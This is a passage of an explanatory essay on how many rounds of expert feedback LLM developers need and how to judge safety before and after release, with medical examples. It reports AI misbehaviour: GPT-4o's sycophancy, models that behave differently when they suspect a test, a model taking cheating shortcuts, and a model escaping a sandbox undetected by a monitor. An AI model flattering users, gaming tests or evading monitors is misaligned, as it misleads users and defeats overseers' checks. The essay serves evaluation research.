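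Even so, the choice of judge made a large difference. By the scores of Meta's reward models, Llama 2 overtook ChatGPT with the third version. With GPT-4 as the judge, the final version beat ChatGPT just over 60% of the time. When people compared the largest Llama 2 model with ChatGPT on a different set of prompts, Llama 2 won 36% of the time and tied 31.5%, so it won about 53% of the comparisons that weren't ties. A developer who planned to stop after overtaking a competitor could therefore stop at quite different points depending on the judge.

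Touvron and colleagues explain why Meta stopped collecting human-written example answers at 27,540. Meta had closely examined 180 examples and found that the model's own answers were often about as good. It then put more of the annotators' time into comparisons. A developer can likewise stop collecting one kind of feedback while the rounds continue.

### Rounds without published results

Meta trained Llama 3 in six rounds. In each round, it collected new preferences and new examples for fine-tuning, and used the latest models to write synthetic data. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* explains that Meta made the prompts more complex as the model improved, to target areas where it lagged. This is a sensible use of annotators' time, but it means their ratings from different rounds aren't comparable. The published benchmark scores are for the finished models, so they don't show how much the sixth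 round improved on the fifth.

Microsoft calls its version of the process a "break-fix" cycle. Developers train candidate models on safety data, test them, and pass the best ones to a separate red team, whose findings guide the next set of training data. *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* reports that the Phi-3 models produced 75% less harmful content on average after "several rounds" of this cycle.

Microsoft tracked safety scores throughout the process but published only a comparison of the start and the end, so readers can't tell how much each round contributed to the 75% reduction. Three rounds that each removed 37% of the remaining harmful content would produce it, but so would a first round that removed 70% followed by two that each removed about 9% of what remained. In the second case, the developer might reasonably have stopped after the first round. Microsoft states that repeated cycles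 dealt with many more risks than a single round of fine-tuning typically can, but it doesn't publish a comparison between the two.

The test also favoured the finished models, because its prompts came from the red team whose findings had guided the training. When the red team later tested a successor, Phi-3.5-MoE, in four languages, it still obtained harmful content in all four.

Developers disclose even less about their rounds in more recent reports. Chalkidis (*Decoding Alignment*, 2025) searched the public documentation of six model families, including GPT, Claude and Gemini, for answers to ten questions about how their developers set goals and collected human feedback. Most of the answers came from early reports, such as those on InstructGPT and Llama 2 (2023). Chalkidis found no figure for the amount of preference data used for any Gemini, Gemma or Qwen model. For Llama 4 (2025), Meta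 says only that it combined human and synthetic data.

### Two studies that report each round

Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, ran two rounds of human feedback at DeepMind. Their agent follows people's instructions in a simulated 3D house, and in this experiment people asked it to build towers out of different objects. The researchers first recorded 55,000 episodes with an agent that had learned only by imitating people. Raters marked the moments when the agent made progress or made a mistake. The researchers trained a reward model on these marks, then used it to train a new agent. They recorded another 66,000 episodes with the new agent and repeated the process.

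Each agent did better than the one before, and the second scored higher than people did on the same task. But the second reward model had learned from both sets of episodes, more than twice as much data as the first, so another 66,000 episodes with the original agent might have helped too. Abramson and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept, and building towers is a much narrower task than giving medical advice.

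A study with doctors went one round further, though it changed only the prompt, not the model. *Generating Question Prompt Lists From Electronic Health Record Data* (He, Bhasuran and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o to read patients' laboratory results and suggest questions for them to ask their doctor. Three family physicians rated the questions.

In the first round, GPT-4o wrote 126 questions for three patients, and the physicians judged 90.5% of them clinically valid. Some of the faulty questions wrongly linked insulin to a thyroid hormone. The researchers then instructed GPT-4o to focus on abnormal results, connect them to the patient's illnesses and medicines, and write only 20 questions per patient. The physicians judged all 60 new questions for the same three patients valid. For the third round, the researchers added examples of good and bad questions to the prompt, but none of the ratings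 changed significantly.

The evidence for stopping after two rounds is weaker than these results suggest. GPT-4o wrote 34 to 48 questions per patient in the first round, so part of the improvement may have come from leaving out the weakest ones. The three physicians also disagreed when each rated all 120 questions from the second round. Two judged 97% and 98% of the questions valid, while the third judged 71% valid.

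The first two physicians' figures had almost no room to improve, so they couldn't show whether the third round helped. The third physician's figure rose to 74%. With this many questions, the true change could be between a fall of about 7 points and a rise of about 13, so the third round may have helped even though the study couldn't detect it.

Patients then found weaknesses that the physicians' ratings had not shown. He and colleagues asked 134 people with chronic illnesses to rate 30 questions from the third round, chosen partly because physicians had rated them well. Eleven of the 30 scored below 3.5 out of 5 for usefulness. A new group of reviewers may still find many problems after the first group has little left to correct.

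### What else changed between rounds

In all five projects, other things changed along with the number of rounds.

| Project | Other changes between rounds |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 | Larger batches, harder prompts, and an additional training algorithm after the fourth version |
| Llama 3 | Harder prompts, a different mix of training data, and new settings for generating answers |
| Phi-3 | New safety data, and a choice among several candidate models in each cycle |
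| DeepMind's agent | More than twice as much data for the second reward model |
| Question lists | Fewer questions per patient, and more patients |

Any of these changes could account for some of the improvement. Llama 2 might have become just as safe, or much less safe, if Meta had collected the same amount of feedback in two large batches. We can't tell from the records whether gains usually flatten after three iterations, as they did in Wolf and colleagues' experiment. Published reports are probably also biased toward rounds that helped, since developers have little reason to write about rounds that didn't.

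A developer could get better evidence with modest effort by keeping every version of the model and running them all on the same fixed test at the end. This would show when the model improved, but it wouldn't separate the effect of the feedback rounds from that of the extra data.

### When reviewers find fewer failures

The rate at which experts find failures depends on the experts as well as on the model, so a low rate may not mean it is time to stop. People who have tested four versions may have run out of ideas, while a new group might find failures within minutes.

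The number of failures found in a round also varies by chance. At Meta's final rate of 0.45 failures per hour, 40 hours of searching would produce 18 failures on average, but any number from about 10 to 27 would be normal. A developer who finds 18 in one round and 12 in the next can't be confident that the model has improved. Even if 40 hours produce no failures, the true rate could be about 0.075 per hour, or one failure every 13 hours.

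In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) show how much a fixed test can miss. They trained OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini to follow the right instruction when two conflict. For example, if the company running an app tells the model to keep a password secret, the model should do so even when a user asks for it. An automated attacker wrote new conflicts throughout training. On one of OpenAI's internal tests, which used a fixed set of attacks, the share the model resisted rose from 44% to 100%.

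The researchers then hired 127 people to attack the model and let them adjust their approach after each failure. For most tasks, those who succeeded split a $510 bounty, which gave participants a reason to persist on hard tasks and keep successful methods to themselves. The last row of the table adds a monitor, a second copy of the model that checks each answer.

| Version | Average attempts per task | Tasks on which the attacker succeeded | Success rate per attempt |
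|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 33 | 36.2% | 1.5% |
| After training | 52 | 11.7% | 0.4% |
| After training, with monitor | 43 | 7.1% | 0.2% |

The training clearly worked, because people succeeded about a third as often even though they tried harder. But a developer who relied on the fixed test would have concluded there was nothing left to find. With about 265 tasks per version, the further drop from 11.7% to 7.1% could be due to chance.

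Guo and colleagues also trained an attacking model against a fixed, finished version of GPT-5-Mini. The attacker's success rate started low and rose gradually as it learned. The number of failures found can therefore rise or fall even when the model under test stays the same.

This study provides little evidence about how many rounds of expert feedback a developer needs, because the improvement came from automated training and most of the attackers were not specialists. But its design is worth copying, because the same pool of people attacked all three versions under the same rules, whereas Meta compared exercises months apart. A developer could have reviewers attack the old and new models in the same blind test, and include some people who have never tested either.

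### Estimating what reviewers haven't found

The number of failures per hour doesn't show whether reviewers keep meeting the same few patterns or find something new each time. The Good-Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, helps to tell these situations apart. The developer sorts all the failures into patterns and counts how many patterns have occurred exactly once. Then

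chance that the next failure belongs to a new pattern ≈ patterns seen exactly once / all failures found

If reviewers have found 200 failures and 12 patterns have occurred only once, the chance is about 12/200, or 6%.

To see why, a developer can remove each of the 200 failures in turn and check whether its pattern still appears among the other 199. The pattern will be missing for the 12 failures that were the only ones of their kind. The next failure comes from the same source, so its chance of showing a new pattern is also about 12 in 200.

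In the first round of the invented case, 16 of the 45 faulty answers shared no pattern with any other. The estimate is therefore 16/45, so about 36% of the next faults would probably be of a kind the pharmacists hadn't seen, which is a strong reason to read more answers.

The estimate also helps the developer predict what more reviewing would achieve. At 6%, reviewing another 50 failures should reveal about three new patterns. If the 200 failures came from 4,000 answers, 5% of answers were faulty, and undiscovered patterns affect about 6% of that 5%, or 0.3% of all answers. That 0.3% could come from a single pattern or dozens of very rare ones, and the estimate doesn't measure how harmful they are. The estimate is also rough because only 12 patterns were seen once, so the true figure could easily be 3% or 10%.

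The estimate applies only to failures found in the same way. If the pharmacists have read only questions about painkillers, a low estimate means they have seen most of what goes wrong with painkillers, but it doesn't cover cough medicines. Red teaming is especially likely to make the estimate too low, because people tend to repeat an approach that has worked, which adds failures without adding new patterns. The developer should calculate a separate estimate for each search method and, when one gets low, try a different method.

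Retraining also changes which failures occur, so the developer has to start counting again with each new model. The estimate depends on how the taxonomy defines a pattern, which is another reason to keep the definitions fixed between rounds. It would always be 100% if every failure counted as its own pattern, and zero if they all counted as "bad advice".

### When raters can't choose between two answers

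As Llama 2 improved, annotators found it harder to say which of two answers was better. The share of comparisons they marked as "negligibly better" or "unsure" rose sharply over the 14 batches, while the share marked "significantly better" fell. This might suggest that there was little left to learn from further comparisons.

Comparisons between similar answers contain less information. On held-out helpfulness comparisons, Meta's reward model predicted the annotators' choice 80.7% of the time when they had a strong preference, but only 54.7% of the time when they were nearly indifferent. For Llama 3, Meta left comparisons between similar answers out of the training data, so the annotators' work on those pairs did not directly improve the model.

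Yet Llama 2's reward models kept becoming more accurate as Meta added data, with no sign of levelling off by the last batch. If Meta had stopped when the choices became difficult, it would have missed some of that improvement.

Raters may also struggle to choose because both answers are bad. In Meta's safety data, which came from prompts written to provoke unsafe answers, both answers were unsafe in 35% of the comparisons. Both were safe in 47%, and only the preferred answer was safe in the remaining 18%. If both answers recommend the adult dose for a child, a pharmacist asked to pick the better one may well mark them as equal. The developer should therefore also ask raters whether each answer is acceptable on its own, as Meta did for safety.

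If both answers are usually acceptable, the developer can switch to harder questions or ask the experts to look for failures. It should also check whether the experts agree with each other, because experts who apply opposite standards can produce an average that looks like indifference.

### When gains are small or fixes break other answers

Suppose that in a later round the new model fixes 14 of the 300 answers in the pharmacists' test set and breaks 8. Its score rises by 6 answers, or 2 percentage points. If each of the 22 changes had been equally likely to be a fix or a break, a result at least this good would occur 14% of the time, so the developer can't be confident that the model has improved.

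That doesn't show the round was useless. If three rounds in a row each fixed 14 answers and broke 8, the total would be 42 fixes and 24 breaks, and chance alone would produce a result that good only about 2% of the time. A developer who stopped after the first small gain would have missed a real improvement. It is therefore better to compare the latest model with both the previous one and the one from several rounds earlier.

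A developer can also stop too early because a model passes the release test by luck. Suppose a model that isn't ready has a 10% chance of passing. If the developer runs the test after each of five rounds and stops at the first pass, the chance of a lucky pass is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. The developer can reduce this risk by confirming any pass on questions it hasn't used to test earlier models.

When a round breaks about as many answers as it fixes, further rounds of the same kind may still be useful, because some errors matter more than others. A round that corrects eight overdoses and introduces eight unnecessary questions is well worth keeping. A round can also produce a clear gain on its target but losses elsewhere. After the training in *IH-Challenge*, GPT-5-Mini's win rate against an older OpenAI model in ordinary chat fell from 71% to 66%, and its score for matching users' preferences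 fell from 0.46 to 0.40. Guo and colleagues consider these losses slight, but a developer whose users mainly want pleasant conversation might disagree.

Equal numbers of fixes and breaks may also mean the training method needs to change. When Llama 2 became worse at rhyming, Meta changed its training data and carried on. Adding contrast cases may also help if a model has learned a fix too broadly. If the breaks continue after such changes, the developer has a better reason to stop.

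Sometimes a developer runs out of time before any of these signals appears. Meta trained a 34-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 and reported its results, but delayed the release because it hadn't had time to red-team the model sufficiently. It released the other three sizes on schedule.

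## Whether review before release is enough

Expert reviewers might read a few thousand answers before a release. A popular model then writes millions more, so even a careful review can't rule out a fault that turns up once in ten thousand answers.

### What a clean review can rule out

Suppose the pharmacists read n random answers and find no faults. If the true share of faulty answers is p, the chance of that result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest fault rate that would still give a clean review 5% of the time is the p for which

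(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

When p is small, the left side is close to exp(−np). The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so p ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 1,800 clean answers, the developer can be 95% confident only that fewer than 1 in 600 answers is faulty. If people ask the model a million questions a day, there could still be almost 1,700 faulty answers daily.

The rule assumes the pharmacists recognise every fault. If they catch only half, the limit doubles to 1 in 300. It also assumes the answers are independent and resemble those users will get. If the 1,800 answers come from 60 long conversations, the review is less informative than it looks, because one misunderstanding can spoil a whole conversation.

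Rare situations are even harder to catch in review. If 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, as OpenAI estimates, a developer would have to draw about 30,000 random messages to be 95% sure of including one. Reading them at two minutes each would take 1,000 hours, and one message is too few to judge how well the model handles such users. If the model mishandles a tenth of the messages showing such signs, the developer would need about 300,000 random messages to be 95% sure of including a single bad answer.

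Targeted sampling solves much of this problem. Suppose the developer searches for messages with signs of psychosis, and clinicians find no faults in the model's answers to 300 of them. By the rule of three, fewer than 1% of such answers are faulty. These messages make up 0.01% of the total, so this fault can affect at most about one answer in a million overall. With random sampling, the clinicians would have to read 3 million answers without finding the fault to reach the same limit.

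But the result holds only for the kind of message the search finds. A search for people who mention hearing voices will miss someone who calmly explains that the neighbours keep moving the furniture at night. The developer also has to know what to search for, and the Good-Turing estimate can't help with kinds of search nobody has tried.

Reviewing a sample of answers doesn't help much with a fault that is common but too slight to flag in any single answer. OpenAI released a model with such a fault in 2025.

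### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that the user ratings probably made things worse because they can favour agreeable answers. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first account of the episode,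 attributes it to too much attention to short-term feedback. For example, a user may give a thumbs-up to an answer that calls their business plan brilliant, then regret the plan a year later.

OpenAI had reviewed the update in several ways before releasing it.

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests | Generally good, but no release test measured sycophancy |
| Trial with a small number of users | The users seemed to like the new model |
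| Hands-on testing by internal experts | Some felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but nobody explicitly named sycophancy |

Some expert testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI then had to decide whether to hold back an update with good test results because of a few subjective warnings. It released the update, mainly because trial users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

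OpenAI watched early use over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night, the company edited the system prompt to reduce the damage. On Monday it began to restore the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

Expert review was still useful here. The experts noticed something that the automated tests and the user trial had missed, even though they were model designers and not clinicians. But OpenAI had no way to turn a vague warning into a test. For example, it could have given the old and new models the same 200 doubtful plans and counted how often each model approved them. Another round of the same review would probably have produced the same good scores and left the experts with the same unease.

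A larger user trial would probably not have helped either. The trial measured whether people liked the answers, and they did.

OpenAI changed its release process afterwards. Problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, can now block a release even when the evidence is a matter of judgement and the user trial looks good. The company also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give hands-on testing more weight, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before its general release. It acknowledged that its tests will never catch everything.

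### Long conversations, different users and later changes

Reviewers who rate single answers don't see what happens late in a long conversation. Suppose a model has a 0.2% chance of going wrong at each turn. Only 1 in 500 answers would be faulty, but 18% of conversations with 100 turns would contain at least one fault. That share could be higher if the model builds on its earlier mistakes, or lower if the faults cluster in a few conversations.

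An expert who tests a model from a new account would miss problems caused by its memory of a user, because a new account has no stored memories. OpenAI saw cases in which ChatGPT's memory made sycophancy worse, although it has no evidence that memory does so in general.

Users also bring problems that reviewers didn't expect. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI wrote that people had started to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen less of a year earlier and had not made a primary focus. A panel chosen to match last year's users could therefore be wrong for this year's, even if the model hasn't changed.

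The model usually does change. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in less than a year, each with new training. A developer may also edit the system prompt or connect the model to new sources of information. If the pharmacists approved the March version, their approval doesn't automatically cover the version users get in June. Repeating the full review after every small edit would cost too much, but the developer can at least rerun the regression suite and have an expert spend an hour with the new version.

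### Models that suspect a test

A review is also less useful if the model behaves differently when it suspects it is being tested. The UK's AI Security Institute, which examines leading models before their release, warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make it possible to oversee models are weakening. In the technical paper behind that report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

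*AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026), a Chinese news account of the findings, reports that in 96% of runs of a pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. It also reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its thoughts.

A model can suspect a test without acting differently, so the 96% doesn't show how far off the results were. Anthropic's own audits come closer to showing this. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic found awareness of a test had shaped a real choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. But cheema criticizes the company for giving little or no estimate of how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction.

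A small experiment suggests that telling a model it is being tested can have a large effect on its behaviour. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34% of attempts at a task designed to tempt it into cheating. When the prompt began with a line explaining that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line hardly affected the earlier Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a few days and used a single task, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

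Tests can also make a model look worse than it is. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models behaved in OpenAI's safety tests with how they behaved in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests, and the gap was largest for the models that most often stated the test's purpose incorrectly. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test measured changed the results substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the description was correct.

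The results of the two experiments may be consistent, because the line that peralice added also told the model that its behaviour was being tested. Both experiments involved agents carrying out tasks, so the effect on medical advice could differ. Still, 300 tidy questions in a row about children's doses look very much like a test of children's doses. A model that recognises this may check ages more carefully than it would for a parent who mentions the child's age in passing. The pharmacists can make their test more realistic by using real users' wording and mixing the important cases with ordinary ones.

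### Harmful advice from released models

Released models still give medical advice that specialists consider dangerous, and not only in rare cases. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) built a test from real electronic consultations at Stanford, in which a general physician writes to a specialist for advice about a patient. They changed details to protect the patients' privacy. The test has 100 cases in ten specialties, plus 1,000 variants. Physicians rated 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a scan or starting an antibiotic, by how much good or harm each would do. For the most serious category of harm, three physicians had to agree.

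The latest version of the study focuses on 20 notable language models and four AI tools made for clinicians. Following the advice could cause severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. The clinical tools, which look up medical sources before they answer, had the lowest rates. In more than 80% of the severe errors, the system left out something important.

These rates describe injuries that could occur if somebody followed the advice to the letter and did nothing else, rather than actual injuries. The automatic grader was also strict, and often counted an action as missing when the answer only implied it. Many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a physician might add without being told, but a patient reading the answer alone would be less likely to do so.

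Wu and colleagues' findings suggest that a review before release can miss some failures. When they changed details in the cases that should not have affected the advice, such as an unrelated illness in the patient's past, every model did worse. A model that passes on cases worded by pharmacists may therefore fail when a user describes the same problem differently. They also typed about a tenth of the cases by hand into products for clinicians. Wherever they could compare the results with automated testing through a direct software connection, the product did worse. The two tests were run at slightly different times, so an update may explain some of the gap, but the gap is still a good reason to review the finished product as well as the model behind it.

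A physician who checks the answers is only a partial safeguard. In a randomised part of the study, 101 physicians wrote treatment plans with and without access to GPT-5.4. They did better with it, but often left out good recommendations it had given them and still scored below many of the AI systems working alone.

The study also gives a reason not to delay release too long. Doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases, more than any of the models tested. That comparison overstates the models' benefit, since a patient without access to AI can usually still see a doctor. But specialist care is scarce in many places, so a developer who spends another six months on review leaves some people without advice during that time.

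### Where review before release comes closest to being enough

The rule of three applies to samples, but some tools are narrow enough to test completely. Suppose a tool only looks up a child's dose from the medicine, its form and the child's weight. With 40 medicines, 5 forms and 30 weight bands, there are 6,000 combinations. Pharmacists could check every one, and if the tool gives only fixed answers, the only remaining uncertainty is how people use it. A tool that can also chat about the result is much harder to test.

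Most medical tools fall somewhere between that and ChatGPT. For these, a developer can restrict the use, test heavily with clinicians, and then let the first patients use the tool under supervision. Google did this with AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer), which asks patients about their symptoms before an appointment. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) describes the study, which ran at a Boston primary care practice from April to November 2025.

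The researchers revised AMIE's prompts and the stages of its conversations using extensive feedback from clinicians and simulated patients. They did not retrain the underlying model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, for medicine. Earlier versions of AMIE had already gone through studies with actors playing patients.

The clinic study was open only to adults with a single complaint, and only after clinic staff had decided that they didn't need emergency care. It excluded people with a known pregnancy and anyone seeking help for their mental health, since the researchers had not validated AMIE for psychiatric problems.

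One of seven physicians watched each conversation live. The physician had to step in if there was an immediate concern about harm to anybody, if the conversation caused the patient serious distress, if AMIE's advice could do clinical harm, or if the patient asked to stop. Afterwards, the physician spoke to the patient and corrected any mistakes. The patient then saw a different clinician, who had received the transcript.

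The preprint reports on 100 patients, and the physicians never had to stop a conversation. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the one in the patient's records eight weeks later in 90% of cases, and ranked it in the top three in 75%. Evaluators who didn't know which treatment plans came from AMIE found no significant difference in safety between its plans and the clinicians', but rated the clinicians' plans more practical and cost-effective. The clinicians had seen AMIE's list of diagnoses before the appointment, so the comparison doesn't show how they would have done without it.

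In October, Schaekermann (2026) announced the journal version in *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that this version included 98 patients and that the physicians corrected or added to as many as six of the conversations. It also notes that the study had no comparison group and that Google's parent company paid for it.

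With no stops in 98 conversations, the true rate of stops could still be as high as about 3%, by the rule of three. That rate would be alarming for an unsupervised tool, but it is acceptable in a first trial because a physician was watching and every patient had an appointment within five days. The study is good evidence that supervised use can be safe for patients like these. It also supports treating the first real use as one more stage of review, with experts still present.

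Supervision matters most for harms that users can't detect. A user may notice flattery or rudeness and complain, but few parents would notice that a dose is too high for their child's weight, and hardly anyone can give an answer a thumbs-down for leaving out a warning they had never heard of. Since most of the severe errors Wu and colleagues found were omissions, a developer can't count on users to report them. Experts have to look for these errors both before and after release.

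### Staged release and monitoring

In a staged release, a small share of users gets the new model first. Suppose these users have 2,000 conversations a day with the medicines assistant, and one conversation in 5,000 contains a dangerous fault. Over a week, there is a 94% chance that at least one of the 14,000 conversations contains the fault. But if users report only 1 in 20 such faults, the chance that the developer hears of one is about 13%. A week without reports is therefore weak evidence that the model is safe.

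An automatic monitor can help the experts decide what to read. Suppose it flags 90% of dangerous answers and 1% of harmless ones. If 20 out of 100,000 answers are dangerous, the monitor flags 18 of them along with about 1,000 harmless ones. Reading these roughly 1,018 answers would be tedious, but the pharmacists would find 18 dangerous ones, compared with an expected 0.2 in a random sample of the same size.

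The two missed faults won't appear in the flagged answers, so the pharmacists should also read some answers that the monitor passed. If the monitor is another language model, it helps to choose one from a different company. Wu and colleagues found that combinations of models from several developers did better than models reviewing their own developer's work, probably because models from different developers shared fewer mistakes. The final reviewer also had to be a strong model.

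Monitoring is less dependable when a model acts on its own and has a reason to avoid detection. In one of AISI's experiments, researchers told models to break out of a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what a program can do, while a monitor checked only their actions. 凤凰网科技 reports that Mythos 5.2 escaped from the weakest sandbox without raising an alarm in 45% of the runs in which it tried, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. The version tested had its safeguards off, and a model that answers questions about ibuprofen has much less opportunity to hide what it does. But a developer of agents can't rely on monitoring to make up for a weak review.

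OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists several methods that the company uses together, including fixed tests, monitoring during training, monitoring of internal use, simulated deployment and audits that try to provoke bad behaviour. Internal use is a sensible first stage because staff can report problems before the public sees the model. But staff are unlikely to resemble the public. Engineers, for example, probably ask few questions about teething gel.

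The next round of expert feedback naturally starts with the faults found after release. OpenAI's mental-health programme of 2025 was such a round, since it retrained a model that people were already using. Conversations in which the model failed contain users' own words and show which situations the reviewers overlooked. The developer needs permission to use these conversations and should remove personal details before the experts read them.

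The GPT-4o episode suggests some caution when developers use public ratings. A thumbs-down is a useful sign that an answer is worth a second look, but training directly on the ratings rewards whatever users enjoy. It is safer to use the ratings to help choose which answers the pharmacists read, and to train on their conclusions.

A developer shouldn't wait for the next round of feedback to act on a serious fault. OpenAI could limit the damage within hours because it could edit the system prompt and still had the previous model to return to. A developer should keep the previous model available and decide in advance who can restore it. If one confirmed overdose is enough to withdraw the medicines assistant, the team should agree on that beforehand.

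### Rules for medical devices

For medical devices, monitoring after release is a legal duty. The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 requires manufacturers to collect and analyse safety data for as long as a device is in use, and to report serious incidents to the authorities. US rules also require manufacturers to report deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused.

Rules written for equipment that rarely changes are awkward to apply to AI models that are retrained often. In December 2022, the US Congress let manufacturers get updates authorised in advance through a predetermined change control plan. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) finalised guidance on using these plans for AI software in December 2024. The manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will test them and what risks they carry. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer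 can make those changes without a new application. The EU's AI Act of 2024 has a similar provision for high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Changes that the developer planned and documented at the first assessment don't require a new one.

A plan of this kind could cover much of an ordinary round. The developer might commit to adding examples about children's doses, testing the updated model on held-out cases and rejecting any update that makes more than a fixed share of previously correct answers wrong. Planning for an unforeseen fault would be harder, and the US plans can't extend a device to a new medical purpose.

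Whether these rules apply depends largely on what the maker intends the product for. A tool sold to diagnose illness is normally a medical device, but a general chatbot may not be, even if its users ask it about their symptoms every day.
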